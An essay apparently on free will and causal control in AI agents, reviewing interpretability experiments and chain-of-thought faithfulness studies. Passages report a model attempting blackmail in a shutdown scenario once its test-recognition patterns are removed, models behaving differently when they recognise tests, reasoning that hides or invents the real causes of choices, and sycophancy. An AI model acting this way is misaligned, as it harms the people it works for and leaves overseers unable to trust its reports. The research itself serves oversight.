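If randomness doesn't give a system control over its actions, we shouldn't expect predictability to take that control away. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. His friends can predict his order because they know what he likes, but that is hardly a reason to think he doesn't control what he orders. The travel agent may be predictable in the same way, because it has a goal and acts on it.

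Predictability isn't evidence of control either. The agent that books trains whatever the customer's circumstances is at least as predictable as the flexible one that takes her operation into account. The difference is that we can predict the flexible agent only if we know the reasons it has been given, whereas we can predict the other just by knowing that it books trains.

List's account limits how predictable an agent can be. If 99 of 100 realizers of A led to the train, we could predict the booking almost perfectly, and the flight would still be possible. If all 100 led to the train, A would determine the booking. So either List's friends cannot predict his drink with complete certainty from his psychological state, or his alternatives come from something other than the structure in the four-state example.

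### Can an intention settle what is still open?

List needs the agent's high-level state to leave its action open, because otherwise the agent has no alternatives. He also needs the agent's intention to settle the action, because otherwise the intention doesn't make the difference. If the high-level state includes the intention to book the train, it is hard to see how he can meet both requirements.

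List addresses a closely related problem that the philosopher Alfred Mele calls present luck. If an agent's whole psychological state allows it to do either of two things, whichever it does seems to be a matter of luck. He answers that three claims can all be true of someone who chooses A over B: the person endorses A and chooses it on that basis, B was also possible, and the intention to do A made the difference. As before, only the nearest possible situations count for the last claim.

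This restriction makes the claims consistent. Suppose the agent intends to book the train, and every nearby realizer of that intention leads to booking the train, while one remote realizer leads to booking the flight. Then the intention makes the difference to what the agent does, and booking the flight is still possible. But in the remote case, the agent books the flight while intending to book the train. Nobody would want free will for the sake of such alternatives, since they resemble the fault on Anthropic's Google chips that sometimes dropped the most probable token.

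A better solution is to separate the time before the intention forms from the time after.

| Stage | High-level state | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent compares the train and the flight | It forms either intention |
| 2 | The agent intends to book the train | It books the train |

The agent has alternatives at stage 1, and its intention settles the booking at stage 2. The two requirements no longer conflict, because they apply at different times. List likewise tells Nautilus that his other options remain available until he chooses.

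But we still have to explain why the agent forms one intention rather than the other. The low-level states a1 and a2 realize the same high-level state, so the agent has the same goals and beliefs in both. If a1 leads to one intention and a2 to the other, some other difference between them must be responsible, perhaps the random seed or the number of other customers using the service. A random draw might lead the agent to begin its comparison with "Emissions" in one run and "Travel time" in another, and that could lead it to form different intentions. The intention would control the booking, but the agent's goals and beliefs would not have determined which intention it formed.

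List's appeal to endorsement helps with part of this. If the agent cares about emissions and forms the intention to take the train in 95 per cent of runs, its goal explains why that intention was likely. The goal doesn't explain why the agent chose the train *on this occasion*, since the agent had the same goal in the runs where it chose the flight. And if the agent endorses the train only as it forms the intention, we can ask what explains the endorsement.

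Suppose instead that the agent's goals and beliefs do settle which intention forms. This explains the intention satisfactorily but leaves the agent no alternatives at stage 1. We could look for alternatives earlier, before the agent had read the emissions figures, but we would face the same choice between luck and determination. If we kept going back, we would eventually reach the customer's message and the model's training, which came before the agent began to choose.

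The tension disappears if we leave the agent's goals out of the state that has to allow both bookings. Given the route, the tools and the customer's budget, the agent can book either the train or the flight, and its goal determines which. Decision theory, which List relies on for his claim that people have real options, works much like this. A decision theorist first sets out the options, then adds the agent's beliefs and preferences, and often finds that only one option is best. The set of options shows what the situation allows, but not that someone with those beliefs and preferences might have chosen differently. This is a problem for List because it comes close to the conditional reading he rejects, on which the agent could have booked the flight only in the sense that it would have done so with a different goal.

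That seems to be enough for causal control. Imagine two travel agents with the same goal and the same beliefs. One always books the train on ordinary trips, but would book the flight if we removed its goal or gave it a good enough reason. The other is the same, except that it books the flight in one run out of twenty because of its random seed. By List's standard, only the second agent could have done otherwise, yet it has slightly less control over its bookings than the first.

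## Which internal states have experiments shown to drive a model's behaviour?

Removing a travel agent's goal is easy in a thought experiment, but in a real language model researchers have to find the activations that realize a state and change them while the model runs. They have done this with planned words, unspoken steps in reasoning, emotions and the recognition of being in a test, and the model's output changed in each case. The evidence is strongest for states that affect a few words or a single answer, and there is much less evidence for lasting goals like the travel agent's.

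### From reading a state to changing it

Suppose researchers are looking for the low-emissions goal. They run the agent on several hundred trips with a sentence about emissions in its instructions, then on the same trips without it, and record the activation vector at one layer each time. The difference between the two averages is a candidate pattern:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the sentence}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it}).$$

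After scaling $v$ to length 1, they can measure the pattern's strength on a new trip as $h \cdot v$. So far they have only read the activations. They have to change the pattern to find out whether it affects the booking.

| Method | What researchers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Take the pattern out of the activations | Absence condition: does the action stop? |
| Insertion | Add the pattern on varied prompts where it was missing | Presence condition: does the action follow? |
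| Swapping | Replace one state with another | Both conditions, but only for this pair of states |
| Graded steering | Add different amounts of the pattern | Control variable: does the action change systematically? |

Removal, which researchers also call ablation, sets the strength of the pattern to zero ($c = 0$ in the earlier steering formula).

In the simplest kind of swap, researchers save an activation vector from a run in which the agent has the goal. They then use it to overwrite the activations at the same layer and position in a run without the goal, and check whether the agent now books the train. This copies everything in the saved vector, including details of the first trip unrelated to emissions.

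A narrower swap exchanges the strengths of two patterns and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If $c_s$ is the strength of the state the model actually has and $c_t$ is the strength of the one researchers want to put in its place, the change is

$$h_{\text{swapped}} = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

For example, if the strengths are 5 and 1, this adds four units of the new pattern and subtracts four of the old one.

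### A readable state may have no effect

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, that was equally easy to read in four kinds of task but affected the answers in only two. They looked for patterns linked to words the model might say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the network's final vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. It then averages the result over a thousand texts:

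$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn the final vector into token scores gives one pattern for each token in the vocabulary. The pattern for "Spanish" tends to make the model more likely to say "Spanish" now or later, whatever the text is about.

The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. The lens picked up the language's name about equally often in all four kinds of task. The researchers then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now identified the Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish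 text. The researchers found the same difference between tasks across eight passages. Reading the activations alone would have given equally good evidence that the pattern was driving all four tasks.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. In another experiment, the model continued texts with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines at about the right place, although the lens picked up no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, the lens picked up numbers and the model answered 46. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The model must have tracked the length in some form that the lens doesn't detect. It may do the same with Spanish, so the Spanish swap shows only that continuing the passage doesn't depend on the particular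 pattern that was swapped.

For the same reason, locating emotions in a model isn't enough to show what they do. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes 171 emotion patterns at one layer of an open model, but lists steering and removal among the experiments nobody has yet run on them.

An early experiment that altered a model's internal states as well as reading them used Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they changed the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

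### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Because the model writes one token at a time, it could in principle write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. One of its couplets rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit".

The researchers used a second network to break the model's activations down into features, each of which tends to stand for one concept. Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for the planned word and added those for another word, the line ended differently. The same change at other positions in the text had no effect. This control is useful because it uses the same features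 rather than random ones, and it suggests that the model chooses the ending at the line break.

This experiment tests both conditions, since it removes one plan and inserts another. But changing the last word of a line doesn't by itself show that the model was planning, because the features might only affect that word when the model reaches it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition, under which a planned word must also help cause the words that prepare for it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" beforehand. Some models had a feature for the coming word that made them write "an", and removing it changed what they wrote.

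Gurnee and colleagues give an example from verse that fits the stricter definition. Their model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night" with a line ending in "coming fight". When they replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore affected the word before it as well as the last word.

This example is a single couplet, and such planning may not be typical. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits like Haiku's in other language models. But *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* finds that although models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, even large ones seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

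### A spider becomes an ant

A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first work out that the animal is a spider. The lens detected "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6.

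They repeated the experiment with 50 questions of this kind, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5, 70 per cent on the larger Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain this, since it would cause wrong answers, but they would not fit the replacement so often.

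The model seems to use the animal to work out the number. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the animal swap worked only because the pattern for "ant" already contained a little of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A belief should also affect more than one answer, just as the travel agent's goal should affect hire cars as well as trains. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by using the same swap with different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They also tried 192 combinations of questions and replacements, covering countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when they doubled its strength.

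The inserted states fail the presence condition by List and Menzies's strict standard, which requires the expected answer to follow in every relevantly similar case. The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and swaps involving numbers failed especially often. Either the model works with small numbers in some other way, or the lens patterns don't match its representation of them. If the patterns don't match, the experiment didn't insert the intended state, so the failure doesn't count against that state. The results do support the probabilistic claim that these states make the expected answer much more likely.

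Anthropic's researchers ran the main experiments on their own company's models. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, explains the lens and reproduces a small example on an open model, which others can examine.

### Decisions and the recognition of a test

The states so far are closer to beliefs or plans for a sentence than to the goals behind an action. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes nearer to an intention. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, the lens mainly picked up "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the two strategies changed the choice from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Each strategy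 therefore met both conditions here, but two prompts are a very small set of situations, and the choice had no consequences.

A larger experiment tested the model in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive. The model learns from company emails that the executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the scenario as a test, and the lens detected words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the patterns for 28 such words and word fragments and ran the model 30 times on each of six prompts.

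| | Unaltered | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Removal tests the absence condition, and the results differ for the two actions. Recognising the test made a large difference to whether the model mentioned it. It made a much smaller difference to whether the model refrained from blackmail, because it still refrained in 167 of 180 runs without the patterns, generally on ethical grounds. Even so, the 13 attempts are unlikely to be a coincidence. If removing the patterns had no effect, each attempt would have been at least as likely to fall among the unaltered runs, so the probability of all 13 falling on the other side would be less than

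$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = \tfrac{1}{8192}.$$

This calculation treats the runs as independent even though they share six prompts, which favours the finding. It also compares them with unaltered runs, so some of the attempts may have come from disturbing the model in general. Some of the 28 items, such as "fals" and "experiment", may also have other functions in the network.

In the experiment that came closest to removing a lasting value, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, where the lens picked up words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity". When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, most of the improvement disappeared, so the patterns did affect the behaviour, at least in the kinds of conversation they tested. Whether such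 patterns amount to the model's own values is a separate question about how to attribute goals.

### Turning an emotion up and down

Swapping or removing an internal state compares only two settings, but a control variable must also affect behaviour at the values in between. Researchers have most often tested these intermediate values on internal patterns that represent emotion concepts, whether or not the model feels anything.

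*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. It took emotion patterns from images, added them to the activations at strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, and also subtracted them. Adding a pattern made the model more likely to predict that emotion and, on average, less likely to predict competing ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and smaller changes had smaller effects in the same directions. The experiments covered three models and two sets of images, and included random patterns of equal size and patterns at right angles to the emotion patterns. The emotion patterns changed the predictions selectively, as we would expect of a control variable, though the predictions were labels for pictures.

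*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models it tested, but at similar steering strengths the activation of the target emotion rose by between 17 and 7,591. The paper attributes much of this range to how unevenly the models' activations spread in different directions, not to how strongly the models represent emotions. These figures measure a change inside the model. To measure how well an emotion controls an agent's actions, we would need a similar table of its choices, like the invented one for the travel agent's bookings.

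Some results involve behaviour closer to choice. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the original emotion study, by Sofroniew and colleagues, shifted a model's measured preferences by steering it along emotion patterns. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) describes persona vectors, which are patterns for character traits, as tools for monitoring and controlling traits such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). A trait like sycophancy resembles a lasting goal because it affects many different conversations, but it may be only a tendency, like that of the travel agent that books trains regardless of their emissions.

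### Would any change of the same size do?

Any large enough change to the activations will alter what a model writes. Researchers therefore often add a random pattern of the same length for comparison. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between a random pattern and a given one is typically about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64}.$$

A random change of length 10 disturbs the network as much as adding 10 units of the low-emissions pattern, but it changes the strength of that pattern by only about 0.16. If both changes made the agent book the train, we would learn little about the goal from the booking.

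Passing this comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because networks amplify some directions more than others. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the next feed-forward block amplified lens patterns about ten times as much as random ones. Two changes that start out equal in size can therefore differ greatly a layer later. A random change may have less effect because the network hardly responds to it, rather than because it has the wrong meaning.

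A stricter comparison uses a change that also concerns the concept. Gurnee and colleagues measured a pattern for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made up of lens patterns and a remainder. They swapped each part separately in two experiments. In the first, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it. The second used 90 questions like the one about the spider.

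| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to the two-step question comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens patterns for the words themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens patterns held fixed | No effect | 6% |

In the naming experiment, the researchers made every change the same size. The remainder contained about 93 per cent of the variation in a concept's pattern but had very little effect on the answer. So among patterns that carry information about the same concept, some affect the output a lot and others hardly at all.

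### States the model would not reach by itself

An intervention can also put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model was steered towards joy or anger. Three raters who didn't know which was which all agreed that the tone had shifted in the intended direction. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. This shows that the steered pattern can affect tone, but not that an ordinary level of anger would affect the model's writing in the same way.

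Removal can have the same problem. Suppose the strength of the travel agent's low-emissions pattern is about 5 when it has the goal and about 1 when it doesn't. Setting the strength to 1 would show what the agent does without the goal better than setting it to zero, which would create a state that never occurs on ordinary trips. Similarly, an insertion should set the strength close to 5. If the agent books more trains only at a strength of 50, we have learned little about its normal bookings.

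Some networks can partly correct for artificial states. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into ordinary sentences, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to what one country or the other would normally produce.

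This also bears on multiple realizability, because two blends on the same side of the threshold differ in the early layers but lead to nearly the same state in later ones, much as two voltages above a transistor's threshold both switch it on. Once we know which country the later state represents, the exact blend makes little further difference. This is a small experimental example of Woodward's conditional irrelevance, though it concerns the identity of a country rather than a goal.

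### A pattern may contain more than its name suggests

A pattern that researchers call "low emissions" may also contain other things. If the texts they used to find it mention trains whenever they mention emissions, the pattern will include something about trains. Adding it could then make the agent book more trains without making it care more about emissions. Emotion patterns can likewise pick up the subject matter of the texts they come from, and *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* proposes a way to remove it.

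Random patterns can't expose this mistake, since they represent neither emissions nor trains. A better check is to use a situation where a low-emissions goal and a preference for trains would lead to different bookings. On the route with the old diesel train, which emits more than the flight, a stronger low-emissions goal should lead the agent to fly more often. If adding the pattern makes it take the diesel train, researchers have strengthened a preference for trains. The author and animal questions in the earlier experiments provide a similar check, because each replacement should produce a particular answer that a vaguer effect would not.

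### When another part of the network takes over

Removing part of a network sometimes hardly changes the model's behaviour, because another part takes over its function. Suppose two attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another, can both pass on the travel agent's low-emissions goal. Head A normally does this, but if researchers remove it, head B does it instead.

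| Intervention | Strength of the goal when the agent books | Runs in which it books the train |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95% |
| Remove A | 4.8 | 94% |
| Remove A and keep B at its usual output | 1.2 | 12% |
| Set the goal to its normal level without the sentence | 1 | 10% |

For List and Menzies, the goal makes the difference to the booking and head A's contribution does not, because the agent still books the train without that contribution. Compensation therefore counts in favour of the high-level state here and against the single component. It also supports something they could only assume about the monkeys, that if one realizer of an intention had been absent, another would have taken its place.

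Head A may still be a cause. On Woodward's approach to backups, we keep B as it actually was and ask what would have happened without A. The share of trains falls from 95 to 12 per cent (third row). So in an ordinary run, A carries the goal to the booking, even though the agent could manage without it.

The conclusion would be different if B made the agent book trains without restoring the goal. When researchers removed A, the strength of the goal would fall to about 1, but the agent would still book the train in 94 per cent of runs, so the goal would fail the absence condition. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to measure the goal after removing A and check whether the agent still recommends coaches over hire cars and avoids the old diesel train.

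Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that networks can sometimes restore a state in this way. When they swapped the remainder of a concept in the two-step questions, the answer changed in 28 per cent of trials, but in only 6 per cent when they also held the lens patterns fixed. Later layers had apparently used the remainder to rebuild the concept in the form that affects the answer. Networks might also rebuild a concept that researchers have tried to remove.

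However, some components seem hard to replace. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 9 per cent after they disabled the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that were best at passing on lens patterns. Disabling the same number of random heads in those layers caused no drop, so the rest of the network could compensate for losing random heads but not these.

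Compensation also makes negative results harder to interpret. If the travel agent keeps booking trains after an engineer removes the low-emissions pattern at one layer, the goal may have had no influence on its bookings, or a later layer may have restored the pattern. The engineer can find out which by measuring the pattern again just before the agent books, and by removing it there too.

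## Does the reasoning a model writes down control what it does?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is far easier to read than activations, and it often sounds like an explanation of what the model does next. But if the travel agent writes "The train emits less, so I'll book the train", the text might have had no effect on the booking, and something other than the agent's low-emissions goal might have controlled it.

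Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose the railway pays the travel company a commission, and this is in the agent's instructions. The agent books the train in all four cases below.

| Does the text make a difference to the booking? | Is the stated reason the real one? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent wants low emissions. It works out both emissions figures in writing and books whichever option comes out lower. |
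| Yes | No | The commission leads the agent to write, without evidence, that the flight is often late. It books the train because of that sentence. |
| No | Yes | The low-emissions goal settles the booking before the agent writes anything. The agent then writes that the train emits less. |
| No | No | The commission settles the booking before the agent writes anything. The agent then writes that the train emits less. |

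The reasoning a model writes down can affect a decision only if it comes before the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts models that reason and then decide with models that decide and then explain. When the reasoning comes first, it is part of the input to the decision. If an AI travel agent explains its choice only in the confirmation email, the explanation may be true, but it didn't cause the booking.

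Researchers have several ways to test a chain of thought.

| Test | What researchers do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the text short and ask for the answer at once | Whether the rest of the text makes a difference |
| Inserted error | Put a mistake into the text and let the model continue | Whether the model follows its text when the text is wrong |
| Paraphrase | Reword the text but keep its meaning | Whether the exact wording makes a difference |
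| Resampling | Let the model continue many times with and without a given sentence | How much difference that sentence makes |
| Planted hint | Add a hint that changes the answer, then look for it in the text | Whether the text leaves out something that made a difference |
| Early prediction | Predict the answer from activations before the model has written its reasoning | Whether information about the answer is already there |

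The first four tests examine the text's effect, and only the planted hint tests whether the text is truthful. Early prediction doesn't settle either question, because a model could be likely to choose the train from the start and still switch to another choice as it writes.

### Editing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

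Written reasoning can change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the model was right 42 per cent of the time without reasoning and 43 per cent with it, yet its answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except algebra.

When the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model did no better than without any reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from the extra computation that additional tokens allow. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its content made little difference to accuracy, so the text's effect was largely realization-insensitive, in the sense used earlier.

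A model can often reach the same answer without its written reasoning, yet change its answer when that reasoning is replaced with a misleading version. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested both changes on five small models. In one task, the models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of any model's answers, while replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers.

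So whether the text makes a difference depends on what we compare it with, as Shapiro and Sober argued about causes in general. Suppose the travel agent would book the train with its own reasoning or with none, but would book the flight if someone inserted a paragraph in favour of flying. Its own reasoning fails List and Menzies's absence condition, but the inserted paragraph would make a difference. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) draws the same distinction between a model needing its reasoning and being bound by it.

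### Which sentences matter?

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for hard mathematics problems. To measure the effect of one sentence, they let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared how often each final answer came up.

If the model writes a new sentence with nearly the same meaning, the comparison shows little about whether the content mattered. The researchers therefore counted only the runs in which the new sentence meant something different. Let $p(a)$ be the share of those runs that end in answer $a$, and $q(a)$ the share when the original sentence stays. The sentence's importance is then

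$$\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers. Suppose the travel agent books the train in 90 per cent of runs after writing "Emissions matter most here", and in 40 per cent when it writes something with a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75.$$

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller effects, although they had looked most important when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Both results can hold because the answer depends on the calculation, and the plan determines whether the model does that calculation. Once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually do the calculation the plan requires.

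The experiment shows that particular sentences can change the conclusion of a long piece of reasoning. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers chose ten problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and its answers to those problems were unusually easy to change.

### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

In a planted-hint test, the model answers a question twice, once with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If it switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the written reasoning cites the hint as an influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning that did so ranged across models from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

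Young took the design from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. He cites their figures of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that R1 described a hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The two figures for R1 show how much the rates depend on the hints and the scoring. Young reports that three ways of scoring his own cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

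In a keyword count, Young's models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though the answers might omit the hint simply because they are short. Either way, a customer who reads only the travel agent's final message would often miss what changed its choice.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being false, since no summary of billions of operations could mention everything that mattered. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the probability that at least one would mention the hint. For one small model given the professor's hint, this probability was almost 90 per cent with 16 samples.

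This shows that the model could mention the hint, but not that it usually did. If it mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its texts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a line of metadata, extra attempts hardly helped.

Their other finding, which matters more for control, is that the text often affected the answer even when it left out the hint. Replacing such texts with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the settings they tried, and in up to 60 per cent. They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it, and found that some of the hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. This is like the travel agent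 whose commission leads it to write about late flights. A reader would be wrong about why it booked the train, but right to think that the text affected the booking.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

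More capable models don't necessarily reveal more in their chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, describes Astra as less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there, and better able to control what it writes. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the text. These findings are mostly about what the text leaves out, and they don't show that the text has stopped affecting what Astra does.

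### Decisions before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a choice much like the travel agent's, whether to call a tool. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the choice from the activations of two reasoning models just before the models began to write. The probe scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case where the model calls a tool above a random case where it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

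They then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11 and 79 per cent of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Steering with a pattern for an unrelated true-or-false choice flipped none. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music, but with steering it wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

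Such excuses were common. In one set of 58 flipped choices that two other language models classified the same way, the steered model invented facts or user wishes to justify the call in 53. The steering had changed the choice, so the reason given in the text wasn't the real one.

The written reasoning may still have affected the choices. One of the models could also run without reasoning, and steering then flipped fewer of its choices. On one test, steering towards a tool call flipped 62 per cent of choices with reasoning and 29 per cent without. Steering may therefore have worked partly through the invented reasons. But the researchers steered at every token, so a longer text also gave the steering more steps to act on, which could explain some or all of the difference.

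The probe may also have picked up something other than a decision. When a user asks for the weather and the model has a weather tool, a tool call is likely, so a probe could predict it from the request's trace in the activations even if the model hasn't decided yet. *Why2Speak* (2026) addresses this by comparing a probe with a predictor that uses only the text. In a model that decided without reasoning whether to speak up, the probe scored 0.997 and the text predictor 0.621. In a model trained to reason first, the probe did about as well as the text predictor through most of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. That model seems to have decided while it was writing its reasoning.

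The answer can also be predicted in advance more often when the question is easy. On questions about anachronisms and social norms, Cox and colleagues could predict answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, with scores of at least 0.988, but on logic problems the scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.88. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models. On easier questions, mostly of factual recall, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before another model could tell it from the text. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high cut up to 80 per cent of the tokens with similar accuracy, so most of that text made little difference to the answers. On graduate-level science questions, it cut only 30 per cent.

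A probe that seems to find a model's decision in the middle of its reasoning may also have found only the next word it will write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers and probed activations from just before a model first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6 per cent of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to guessing. But with a different model, ordinary exam questions and a probe that read the whole text so far, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. That set-up is closer to Boppana and colleagues' experiment, so the puzzle result casts less doubt on theirs.

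Theory also gives a reason to expect the text to matter on hard tasks. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Writing down intermediate results lets the next pass continue where the last one stopped. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on tasks that are as sequential as possible, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its chain of thought. Choosing between one train and one flight is not such a task, but planning a trip with ten connections might come closer.

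How much a model's written reasoning controls what it does could change with the model's design. A model depends less on the text if it can carry out more steps before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass activations through the same layers several times, and that some safety experts fear later models will reason in ways people can't read at all.

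### People explain themselves badly too

The early-prediction experiments resemble one that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet ran on people in the 1980s. He asked volunteers to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to note when they became aware of wanting to. Brain activity leading up to the movement began before the time they reported. *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020) describes how the psychologist Daniel Wegner used these results to argue that our experience of causing our actions is an illusion we construct afterwards.

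Alfred Mele has long objected that the early brain activity in Libet's experiment may be an urge, or a step towards deciding, rather than the decision itself. The same could be true of a language model. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end just over 80 per cent of the time, so in some cases the early signal was at most an inclination. Libet's volunteers also had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas the travel agent has usually read the emissions figures and the customer's message before it starts to write. An early decision by the agent could therefore already be a response to reasons.

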